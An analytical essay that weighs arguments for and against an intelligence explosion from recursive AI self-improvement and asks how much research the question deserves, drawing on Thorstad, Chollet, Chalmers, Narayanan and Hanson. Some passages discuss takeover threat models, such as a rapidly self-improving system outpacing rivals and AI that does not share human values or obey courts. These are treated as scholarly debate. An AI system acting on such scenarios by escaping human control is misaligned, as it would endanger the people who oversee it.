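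No serious writer disputes that self-improvement would eventually reach a limit, but a limit doesn't make it safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on self-improving AI, calls the mistake of assuming it does "bounded, therefore harmless" in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He points out that a supernova isn't infinitely hot, but a fireproof suit still wouldn't protect you from one.

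Physical limits make an explosion unlikely only if they are near, and Thorstad doesn't estimate how near they are. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible on a tiny fraction of the power a data centre uses. The difficulty of shrinking transistors also matters less when a company can buy more chips or write software that uses its existing chips more efficiently. Of Thorstad's five reasons, this is the weakest argument against an explosion of limited size.

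### Linear gains from exponential computing power

Thorstad's remaining reason concerns how much performance improves as computing power grows. A 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues found that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs, computing power had grown exponentially while performance rose only linearly. If intelligence behaves like this, it could grow exponentially only if computing power grew faster than exponentially.

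The straight line for chess and Go is partly a product of the logarithmic Elo scale. The same programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. But weather prediction is measured in days of useful forecast, which isn't a logarithmic scale, and each extra day multiplies the computing power needed because small errors in the starting data grow as the forecast runs on. So Thorstad is right about some fields, whatever scale we choose.

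But even a truly linear gain on a test can make a large difference to what gets done. Suppose a research task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish the task 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will finish 90 percent of the time. A company could then hand over the whole task, even though the system's score on a test of individual steps would have risen by less than one percentage point.

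Thorstad invited opponents to name a metric related to intelligence that has consistently grown exponentially, and wrote that nobody had offered a plausible one. METR's time horizon, which has grown exponentially or faster, is now an obvious candidate. The claim that exponential growth in computing power brings "at best" linear gains therefore no longer holds, at least for this measure. A sceptic can still object that hours of human work are as arbitrary a unit as Elo points. That objection has some merit, but it applies equally to the linear trends in Thorstad's evidence.

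Another objection is that equating intelligence with hardware leads to the absurd conclusion that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, when the best chips went from 3,500 transistors to 114 billion. This is a good argument against equating the two, but it doesn't answer the argument from numbers, because 33 million times the hardware may well run millions of times as many copies of a program.

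*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, rejects the idea that intelligent beings can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. If that is right, "33 million times more intelligent" sounds absurd because no such scale exists. A smaller number would have the same problem, as would Thorstad's own "orders of magnitude".

### Chollet's argument from civilisation

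François Chollet's 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" mainly argues that changes to the brain alone can't make a mind arbitrarily intelligent, because intelligence also depends on a body, an environment and a culture. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities, and a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have had no books and little to think about. Chollet also argues that people with exceptionally high IQs don't acquire exceptional power over the world. He expects civilisation as a whole to produce superhuman AI over a long period, and thinks such an AI will be no more able than an individual human to build something greater than itself.

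In his reply, which MIRI published that December, Yudkowsky goes through the essay almost line by line. His best point is that humans are all very similar, so the range of human achievement can't set a limit for minds of a different kind. It would have been a mistake to infer that no human could build a rocket because even the cleverest chimpanzee never had. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without studying human games. In three days it surpassed everything human players had learned about the game.

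AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can sometimes succeed without a civilisation's accumulated knowledge, but it is a weak guide to research. Go has exact rules, and the program could play millions of games against itself at little cost. Testing an idea for training a better AI model may require an expensive experiment.

Chollet's 2017 description of AI systems as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go or sorting images into categories, is out of date. Today's systems learn from a large part of what people have written, use the same software tools as human researchers, and work on many kinds of problem. Chollet was arguing against the idea of a "brain in jar", but a model inside a company's research department isn't one, because it has the culture and tools that he thought a mind needed, and it doesn't need centuries to acquire them.

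His argument from history has held up better. Chollet observed that self-improving loops are everywhere: robots make better robots, empires use their power to expand, and investors reinvest their profits. He claimed that such loops produce linear or S-shaped growth in practice, because other parts of the system become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky answered that world economic output has grown exponentially. This growth refutes Chollet's general claim, but it isn't a precedent for an explosion, because the economy takes decades to double.

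Chollet also claimed that physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than in the half-century before. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear. He blamed human bureaucracies and said that a unified agent wouldn't have this problem, but he gave no evidence for this in his reply. So Chollet's observation stands, although it adds little to what Thorstad says about fishing.

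More recently, Chollet has described intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes him as saying that raising intelligence is less like "making the tower taller" than like "making the ball rounder", and that at some point the ball is already nearly round. Towell accepts that intelligence isn't like height but thinks the rest is mostly wrong. Even if Chollet is right, we would still need to know how close intelligence already is to the bound. A bound on how efficiently one system learns also doesn't limit how many copies of it can run, or how fast.

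### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, start from how slowly new technologies spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They argue that inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people to adopt those products each have their own speed limits. They reject "fast takeoff" scenarios and consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They describe their worldview as their median expectation, but they attach no probabilities to it and don't try to answer the arguments for an explosion one by one.

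Their evidence on adoption is good. Most ChatGPT users, for example, had not changed their habits to use its reasoning models in 2025. O'Reilly reports that fewer than 1 percent of free users and fewer than 7 percent of paying users were using them on a given day.

But the white paper's kind of explosion requires no change outside AI, and adoption is much easier inside the company that makes the model. Its engineers can use a new system in their own research immediately. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that, by May 2026, Claude had written 80 percent of the code merged into the company's own software. Also in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar exception for misuse, noting that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adapt. Progress within AI companies could therefore explode for a while even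 if the rest of the economy changed as slowly as the two expect.

Narayanan's position has shifted a little. In the 2025 remarks that O'Reilly quotes, he didn't expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to the usual slow pattern. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he defended the framework as correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity, and his introduction to the talk named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause of one. If an explosion would make the framework stop applying, the framework can't be evidence against an explosion.

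Narayanan has separate arguments against an explosion. In a September 2026 note about Anthropic's chart of how much research AI does, he warned against assuming that automating tasks will speed up progress, and that faster progress will lead to an explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users gain. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and AI could make this worse if everyone gets ideas from the same few models. He expects people to remain essential for the work between tasks, which is hard to specify and so hard to hand over to AI. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay by another sceptic, likewise accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff.

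The software comparison was a reasonable default in September, but newer evidence counts against it. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had made about as much benchmark progress in one year as they would have made in two at the earlier pace, and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. So automating tasks seems to have sped up progress at one company. This is also some evidence against Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

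Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and METR stressed the uncertainty. Narayanan could add that benchmark scores can rise without much real progress. A doubling of speed is also far short of an explosion. Further increases would have to follow, and Thorstad's arguments about difficulty and bottlenecks give us some reason to doubt that they would.

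The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from forecasters who expect rapid change, identifies self-improvement as the main point of disagreement. They think AI will enter a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will make current calculations about what AI can't do irrelevant. If they are right, most of the evidence about slow adoption matters little. Otherwise, Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity is much more plausible.

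The human bottleneck may also last only as long as people want it to. Narayanan welcomes it because it gives people many chances to check and steer the work, and he proposes regulating fully closed self-improvement loops. Regulating them makes sense only if companies might otherwise build them. His forecast that people will stay in the process is therefore partly a forecast about what companies and governments will choose.

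## The case for studying it even if it is unlikely

Someone could accept most of the sceptics' case and still want academics to study intelligence explosions. Engineers work out how a dam might fail, and pilots rehearse engine failures that most of them will never experience. The value of such work depends on how much it changes what people do, and it can change a lot even when the event is unlikely.

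### Chalmers's two reasons

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers gave a practical reason and a philosophical one. The practical reason is that an explosion would be among the most important events in the planet's history. It might cure every known disease and end poverty, or it might destroy the human race. So "if there is even a small chance" of one, he wrote, we should think about what forms it might take and whether we can influence the outcome.

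His philosophical reason applies however unlikely an explosion is. The argument for an explosion is interesting in itself, and it makes us think hard about what intelligence is, whether machines could be conscious, and whether you would survive having your mind copied into a computer. Philosophers often work on cases they never expect to meet. Decision theorists, for example, have argued for decades about Newcomb's problem, in which a psychologist has put a million dollars in one box only if she predicted that you would leave a second box alone.

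The philosophical reason justifies much less research than the practical one. It gives philosophers something to work on, but it is a poor reason to collect data inside AI companies. The symposium on Chalmers's paper illustrates the difference. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, says that he and Chalmers planned it during a consciousness conference, and that he then invited philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers and others to comment. By Chalmers's count, six of the 26 commentaries were mainly about consciousness or personal identity, and only three about how to handle an explosion.

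Two of the commentators thought people should not spend much time on the subject. McDermott considered environmental catastrophe and nuclear war more important, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett was more worried about our dependence on the internet. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers wrote that a topic can be important even if others matter more. He argued that if there is even a 1 percent chance of an explosion in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. That would still leave thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment. He ended by repeating that the subject combines "fascinating philosophical questions and vital practical questions".

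Chalmers admitted that this thinking might not improve the outcome, but said we can't judge whether it will until we have done a good deal of it. That is a good reason to start, but not to continue if the first hundred people work for ten years and find nothing anyone can use. He also didn't explain how he got from 1 percent to a hundred people, which requires knowing what the research could change.

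### What a study is worth

In 1967, two years after his paper on the ultraintelligent machine, I. J. Good published a short, relevant proof about the value of evidence. The proof, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that a rational person can always expect to do at least as well by getting free information before making a decision, and can expect to do better if there is any chance that the information will affect the decision. Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points to another in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

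In an example with invented numbers, a government can pay 1 unit for a precaution against an intelligence explosion, such as a team of inspectors with the power to halt a dangerous training run. The precaution prevents 20 units of harm if an explosion comes and is useless otherwise, so it is worth buying if the chance of an explosion is above 5 percent (20 × 0.05 = 1). The government puts the chance at 4 percent, so it doesn't buy the precaution.

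Now some researchers propose a study. There is a 1 in 5 chance that the results will be alarming and raise the government's credence to 16 percent. Otherwise they will be reassuring and lower it to 1 percent. (The average is still 4 percent, as it has to be. If the government expected the study to make it more worried on average, it should be more worried already.) Reassuring results change nothing, because the government wasn't going to buy the precaution anyway. After alarming results it buys, and expects to gain 20 × 0.16 − 1 = 2.2 units. The study is therefore worth

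0.2 × (20 × 0.16 − 1) = 0.44

The government should be willing to pay up to 0.44 units, almost half the price of the precaution, to study an event it thinks has a 4 percent chance of happening.

Of a thousand hypothetical governments in this position, 40 will face an explosion. The study alarms 200 of the thousand, and they spend 200 units in total on precautions. Of these 200, 32 do face an explosion, and their precautions avoid 640 units of harm, so the net gain is 440. The other 168 didn't need the precautions, and 8 governments that the study reassured are caught unprepared. So the study is worth doing even though most of its alarms are false and it misses a fifth of the explosions.

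### When the study is worth nothing

The result depends heavily on how likely the government thought an explosion was before the study. The study is equally reliable in every row of the table, giving alarming results in 80 percent of cases where an explosion is coming and in 17.5 percent of cases where one isn't.

| Credence before the study | After alarming results | After reassuring results | Value of the study |
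|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.4% | 0.2% | 0 |
| 2% | 8.5% | 0.5% | 0.13 |
| 4% | 16% | 1% | 0.44 |
| 5% | 19% | 1.3% | 0.59 |
| 10% | 34% | 2.6% | 0.36 |
| 20% | 53% | 5.7% | 0 |

The study is most useful to a government whose estimate is close to the 5 percent threshold, because the results could change its decision. A government that starts at 1 percent wouldn't take the precaution even after alarming results, and one that starts at 20 percent should take it whatever the study finds. A moderate sceptic can therefore have more reason to fund research than someone who is already convinced.

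The table also shows that Chalmers's 1 percent isn't enough on its own to justify the study. If the precaution prevented 100 units of harm instead of 20, the study would be worth about 0.62 to a government that started with a probability of 1 percent. But it would be worth nothing to one that started at 4 percent, which should buy the precaution anyway. Raising the stakes doesn't always strengthen the case for research, because when they are high enough, a government should act without waiting for the results.

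Research can also be useful without changing anyone's credence. Suppose it finds an equally effective precaution at half the price. That precaution is worth buying at any credence above 2.5 percent, so our government, whose credence is 4 percent, would buy it and expect to gain 0.3 units.

All of this assumes that the answer arrives in time. If the government can act only after an explosion has begun, the precaution might prevent 5 units of harm instead of 20. At a credence of 16 percent, the expected saving is then 0.8 units, less than the precaution costs, so even alarming results would come too late to justify it. Academic research is slow enough to make this a serious problem. Thorstad's paper took two years to get from working paper to journal, longer than the white paper's worked example allows between full automation and progress at ten times today's speed. In that example, a three-year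 study that began at full automation would finish after progress had already reached that speed.

Research can also come too early. If superhuman AI were a thousand years away, it would make more sense to leave most of the work to people who will have better evidence. In *The Singularity - Overview and Framework* (2012), which discusses Chalmers's argument, the legal scholar John Danaher wrote that it hardly matters whether superhuman AI is ten or a thousand years away, since an event that is probable and significant enough is worth thinking about now. The argument for waiting was reasonable in 2012, but it is very weak now that AI companies are automating their own research.

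Someone also has to act on the results. Skyrms points out that Good's proof assumes a decision-maker who will respond rationally to the evidence. His counterexample is a "compulsive loser" who learns the truth and then picks the worst option. A government that merely ignored the report would also gain nothing from the study. If there is only an even chance that the government would act, the study's value falls from 0.44 to 0.22.

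The proof also assumes that finding something out doesn't change what you're studying. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. Some research on intelligence explosions could have the same problem. A study that showed companies how to automate their research faster would make an explosion more likely, but a study of warning signs probably wouldn't.

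A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows the real numbers. Many people would say only that the chance is between 1 and 20 percent, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to people with such imprecise beliefs, given some plausible theories of how they should decide. The philosopher Christian Munthe complains that the value-of-information approach can show that some questions aren't worth answering but leaves most cases unresolved. That seems fair, since a funding agency can't use the calculation to decide how many researchers to pay. The calculation is still useful for rejecting proposals, because anyone who seeks funding for a study on practical grounds should be able to name a decision that the results might change.

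### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

The main objection to Chalmers's practical reason is that it seems to justify research on any imaginable catastrophe. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, even a tiny chance of it will outweigh the cost of a study.

Philosophers know this problem from a story by Bostrom, which *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2020) summarises. A mugger without a weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an astronomical reward in return. Pascal doesn't believe him, but he believes in maximising expected value, and the reward is so large that even a minute chance of it is worth more than the wallet. In Balfour's version, the mugger replaces the implausible promise with research on the long-term future of humanity and realistic estimates of the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action will affect it. Someone could use the same argument to apply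 for research funding.

We can't avoid the problem just by saying that tiny chances don't count. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are about to die and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 percent chance of ten years. You accept, and he then offers a hundred years with a probability a further 0.1 percent lower, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, your ticket offers an unimaginably long life, but the chance that it works is less than one in a billion trillion, and you die that night.

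Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value has to accept something unattractive. It can be "reckless" and give up any certain good for a minute chance of something vast enough, be "timid" and sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large gain because of a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Anyone who multiplies probabilities by values, and sets no upper limit on value, is reckless. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) responds that decision theory is only a tool, that it breaks when values are huge, and that we can set it aside when it gives bad results. This is a sensible response to the thought experiments, but it doesn't help a funding agency identify which applicants are making unfounded claims about enormous stakes.

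Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, argues that our usual reason for ending research breaks down when the possible harm is human extinction. We normally stop investigating a hard decision once making it matters more than knowing more, but nothing seems more important than making sure about the end of humanity. Each such risk becomes a "black hole" that could swallow all our time and money. There are also countless imaginable catastrophes, so we might spend everything on whichever one we happened to think of first.

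The worked example provides a partial answer. At a credence of 4 percent, a study that established for certain whether an explosion was coming would be worth 0.04 × (20 − 1) = 0.76 units to the government. Changing the stakes or the credence can raise this figure, but never above 1, the price of the precaution, because a government that would pay more than that for the study could buy the precaution instead. So when a precaution of known cost is available, there is a limit to what we should spend on finding out whether we need it, however terrible the harm. But this limit only moves the black hole from research to precautions, and it doesn't apply to research that looks for a precaution nobody has thought of yet.

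An intelligence explosion may not be improbable enough to raise these paradoxes. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely humanity is to go extinct within a decade, give answers like 10, 20 or 50 percent. None of them argues from a one-in-a-sextillion chance multiplied by the septillions of people who might live in the future. Their estimates are for extinction rather than an intelligence explosion, and people who chose to work on the danger may overestimate it. But even if the estimates are ten times too high, the risk would still be 1 to 5 percent, which is in the range people insure against.

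The chance that any one researcher prevents harm is much smaller. In the example, the study prevents harm only if it gives alarming results and an explosion follows, which has a probability of 3.2 percent. If a hundred people carried out the study, each would be responsible for a small share of both that chance and the cost, so the expected benefit relative to the cost would be the same.

### A floor of positive evidence

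Most defenders of precaution require some positive evidence of a threat before they consider the stakes at all. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, notes that one philosopher calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". Hopster accepts that a greater catastrophe can justify precautions on weaker evidence, but only if there are already good grounds for taking the threat seriously. The fear that 5G phone networks damage people's health fails this test, however many people would be affected, because it has no credible scientific basis.

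Hopster also explains that doubts about the evidence for a particular outcome make that outcome less credible. Doubts about a forecast can justify more caution when we don't know how bad the worst case is, because things might turn out even worse than predicted. But suppose an economic model puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 40 percent, and we think there is a 1 in 10 chance that the model is sound. The model then contributes only about 4 percentage points to our credence, and we would need other evidence to go higher.

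Munthe objects that any such floor is arbitrary. The mathematician Olle Häggström argued that the evidence for existential risks is better than the evidence for eternal damnation, so worrying about these risks doesn't commit anyone to Pascal's argument for believing in God. Munthe replies that we can't decide how much evidence a threat needs without already knowing how much effort we should put into investigating threats, which is what we wanted to find out.

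He is right that nobody can say exactly where the threshold should be, but for most purposes we only need to judge cases that are far from it. Danaher thinks a 10 percent chance of an intelligence explosion would be enough to deserve attention, and that the chance of his car suddenly turning into a shark is not, though he can't say where between them the threshold lies.

Positive evidence also helps because mere possibilities can be cited both for and against the research. Research on intelligence explosions might save humanity, but it might also give someone the idea that destroys it. If these were mere possibilities, neither would be a reason to do anything. *Neuroethics for fantasyland or for the clinic* makes a similar complaint about the ethics of brain technology, where people have often defended speculative work with "mere possibility arguments" that science and careful analysis together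 can defeat.

The idea of an intelligence explosion was much more vulnerable to this complaint in 2010, when it rested almost entirely on philosophical arguments. The recent figures on automated research at Anthropic are evidence that the feedback loop exists, though much weaker evidence that it will keep accelerating for long. So the white paper's version is clearly likely enough to study by any reasonable standard, but the case for studying Thorstad's more extreme version still depends more on the stakes.

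Munthe's preferred solution is to decide in advance when a project will end and what would make us abandon it, even if the exact limits are somewhat arbitrary. This helps because people are reluctant to start big, vague projects, and once they start, they keep finding reasons to go on. The approach would suit research on intelligence explosions well. A funding agency could, for example, pay for five years of work on the returns to research and agree to stop early if the estimates settled well below 1. The deadline would also address the weakness in Chalmers's argument that we have to think before we can know whether thinking helps.

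### Plausible, but not something to be confident about

Some writers defend a middle position, that an explosion is a serious possibility but the evidence doesn't justify confidence that it will happen. In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu took this view of explosive economic growth, concluding that it is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Economic growth could stay slow even during a software intelligence explosion, so their conclusion doesn't give us a probability for one.

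Danaher took a similar position in 2012. He found Good's argument plausible but thought it required abilities that amplify themselves and no limits on intelligence or resources, and he couldn't put a probability on those conditions. He was more confident, at about 75 percent, that people would build AI more intelligent than any human. He also thought that many of the practical consequences would be the same with or without an explosion, though perhaps less severe without one. If so, research on how to cope with very capable AI is useful in either case.

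Even Thorstad is close to this middle position on the less extreme economic claims. People can hold it without avoiding the question, because they can say which findings would move them in either direction. They are also more likely than firm believers or sceptics to change a decision because of those findings.

It is less clear how much research the middle position supports. Danaher said that a probable and significant event is worth thinking about, but that "whether it should be one's main preoccupation is another matter". A study worth 0.44 units is a poor use of researchers' time if they could produce 2 units by working on something else.

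## The case for giving it little academic attention

Critics have given four reasons why researchers should mostly work on something other than intelligence explosions: better-documented problems get too little attention, money and talent should go where harm is more probable, the philosophical analysis adds little to what we already know from growth trends, and ordinary AI progress will raise the same problems anyway. Only the argument about money and talent fails completely if an explosion turns out to be likely.

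### The AAAI panel

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked a group of leading AI researchers to consider the long-term future of their field, including "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about it. The group talked by email and phone for several months and met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Its co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman, then published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

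The members complained that the public, science fiction writers and futurists dwell on radical outcomes and overlook more ordinary problems. They wanted more work on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on passing control smoothly between machines and people. They also asked who should be liable when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake, and how people will react to machines that appear to have feelings. They were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, and suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

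Most of that list still looks sensible, and would even if an explosion were likely. Courts, for example, would still have to decide who pays for a machine's mistakes. But the panel also advised on priorities, and that advice depended on how likely it thought an explosion was. The report gives no probability and hardly any argument for the scepticism. The closest it comes is a comparison with an earlier meeting at Asilomar, in 1975, when biologists urgently had to deal with new ways of modifying genes. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its own researchers found the pace a little disappointing. That was a fair description of the field in 2009, but it is a poor one now.

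The panel was also willing to support research on problems that weren't yet well evidenced. It worried that criminals and hostile governments might one day use AI to build malware that learns about its victims. The co-chairs knew of no such attacks, but they recommended research "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". Some members wanted to treat the intelligence explosion similarly, and recommended research to define the term better and distinguish different kinds. The co-chairs thought technical work would probably clarify how likely each kind was. Thorstad opens with the panel's complaint about radical outcomes and says that the singularity hypothesis "drew the panel's ire", but doesn't mention these members.

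In 2009 Horvitz and Selman reported a plan to reassure people, but Horvitz later co-signed the white paper of September 2026, which calls on heads of government to prepare urgently for an explosion. Whatever odds he now gives, the advice has clearly changed. We can't infer from his signature what the other panel members now think, and many AI researchers remained doubtful about related claims. In a survey that AAAI published in March 2025, 76 percent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. That is a different question from whether an explosion is likely, though, because AI could greatly speed up AI research and still be bad at many other things.

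A comment printed with the 2012 version of *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* gives another reason not to worry about neglect. It contrasts the singularity with climate change and argues that "no one need cry in the wilderness for help", because more and more people will join in, mostly for happy reasons. More people have since joined in, but most of them are building AI, so it doesn't follow that enough are studying how fast it might improve.

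### Do extreme scenarios crowd out present harms?

Critics have since made the panel's complaint much more sharply. In a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* examines, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar argument in *Scientific American* that year. Such critics often add that talk of distant catastrophe helps technology companies by drawing attention away from the harm their products already do.

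This is a causal claim, so researchers can test at least part of it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the style the same across topics.

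The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In every group of the June experiment, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

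One result went the other way. In the May experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the larger June experiment, the same headlines raised the rating by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points for that estimate, so a drop as large as May's looks unlikely, though a small one is still possible.

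*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in taking the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a press release from the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments measured what members of the public said just after reading five headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. More importantly, the experiments measured concern, not research funding. Someone filling in a survey can give both kinds of risk a nine out of ten, but grant money or a doctoral student's time that goes to studying one is not available for the other.

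Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that safety accounted for about 2 percent of AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. More recent counts are higher. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, or about 12 percent, were on safety and reliability. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, every paper accepted at the three main machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. Safety's share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

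The shares differ so much partly because the counts cover different papers and define safety differently. None of the counts separates work on long-term safety or intelligence explosions from other safety work. A paper on how to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, for example, is about safety but addresses a present harm. So the share of papers on long-term risks must be smaller than these totals, perhaps much smaller, and the share on intelligence explosions must be smaller still.

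The conference figures limit how much safety research can have crowded out other work. Even if every safety paper in 2026 displaced a paper on something else, other subjects still had more than 91 percent of the programme. Work on bias or privacy may have lost more than its share, which someone could check by classifying the same papers again. The figures cover only papers, however, and a count of grants could look different.

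Some attention to extreme scenarios also helps with ordinary ones. The policies in GovAI's summary of the white paper include outside auditors inside AI companies, emergency plans for cyberattacks, and preparation for disruption in the labour market. People who worry mainly about present harms have reasons to want all of these. A mathematical model of self-improvement is less useful to them, because it does little to help someone refused a loan by a biased algorithm.

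### Money and talent

The best evidence of crowding out comes from philanthropy. Thorstad writes that, through the effective altruism movement, the singularity hypothesis helped to shift donations from causes such as global health to preventing existential catastrophe. Effective altruists try to work out where their money does the most good, so a change in their beliefs about AI can reduce what they give to other causes. Thorstad doesn't estimate how much money moved or say outright that donors should move it back, but the last section of the paper explains why thinking the hypothesis less likely should change what people do.

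One of its examples is the windfall clause, an agreement that would bind AI companies to share profits above a certain level. If an explosion is coming, a few companies could end up with most of the world economy, and in that case Thorstad thinks people should devote "herculean efforts" to such clauses today. If progress will be slower, the clauses are still worthwhile but less urgent. Another example is having your brain frozen or scanned in the hope that a future civilisation will revive you. This is expensive and makes much less sense if the technology to revive you is far off and the company storing you might go out of business first.

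Thorstad applies the same reasoning to the claim that AI might destroy humanity. In the best-known argument for that claim, from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, one system improves so quickly that nobody can compete with it. Without an explosion, rivals have time to catch up and people have time to react. Anyone who still expects a catastrophe has to show how less powerful AI could cause one, and Thorstad notes that even using every nuclear weapon on Earth to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of destroying humanity.

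The threat may also be further away, which is a reason to wait. Safety methods designed for older expert systems, which followed rules written by people, would be of little use for today's neural networks, and today's methods might be just as useless for whatever comes next. Later generations will know more and have more money, and if all goes well, they will have fewer urgent problems, such as extreme poverty, to spend it on.

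Most of this reasoning is sound, but the last step is weak. Someone can doubt that AI progress will accelerate sharply without thinking that powerful AI is far off. Steady progress at the present pace could produce it fairly soon, and the methods researchers develop now might still apply then. Thorstad's examples are also mostly about when to act. Whether to do research is a separate question, because a study can be worth funding precisely when the odds are too low to justify acting yet.

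Donors can move money from AI to malaria nets in an afternoon, but researchers can't switch causes nearly as easily. An economist who models the returns to research would otherwise probably work on some other part of economics, and a philosopher of mind on some other part of philosophy. So if twenty such people study intelligence explosions, we lose whatever else they would have written, which may or may not have been important. The objection is stronger for machine learning researchers, who could easily be making present systems more reliable instead.

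Of the four arguments, only Thorstad's would support more academic attention if an explosion were likely. The claim that lower odds justify less effort implies that higher odds justify more, and Thorstad accepts this for windfall clauses.

### Hanson's reply to Chalmers

The economist Robin Hanson, one of the 26 commentators on Chalmers's paper, agreed with its main prediction. He expected civilisation to have vastly greater mental capacities within centuries, but he didn't think anyone needed Chalmers's argument to reach that conclusion.

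Hanson's own argument extends a long historical trend. While people lived by foraging, their numbers doubled about every hundred thousand years. After they took up farming, the doubling time fell to about a thousand years, and over the past century the world economy has doubled about every fifteen years. Each transition made growth about 65 to 100 times faster. Another like them would make the economy double every two or three months, and Hanson thought it should begin within a century or so if the pattern held. He also pointed out that for many mental tasks our civilisation is already as far ahead of people a hundred thousand years ago as they were ahead of a mouse. Superintelligence in Chalmers's sense is therefore roughly what we should expect if past trends continue.

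Hanson reacted similarly to the dangers Chalmers described, which were that AI systems might compete with people for things both value, and might not share human values. He replied that older generations have always had these worries about younger ones, who take over resources the old would like to keep and abandon the religion, customs and loyalties they grew up with. Contract law already offers a partial remedy, since workers can save for retirement and leave money on conditions. Hanson thought that enforcing such agreements reliably would be much easier than Chalmers's ideal of proving that an AI system, and every system it goes on to build, will always have good values.

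Chalmers answered that the balance of power is different. An AI far more capable than people might not need anything they could pay it with, and might see no reason to obey their courts. In a rejoinder, Hanson, in *When Is “Soon”?*, objected that Chalmers claims to be making a general argument but relies on "foom-like scenarios" when pressed. ("Foom" is a nickname for a very sudden jump in an AI's abilities.)

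Hanson is right about the paper he was criticising, because an argument that allows centuries for superintelligence to arrive adds little to what we can learn from a growth curve. His objection is much weaker against the white paper's explosion, which would take months and start inside a few identifiable companies. We couldn't predict that from any trend in the world economy. Two past transitions are also weak evidence for forecasting a third, and we can't infer from them whether AI research would cause it.

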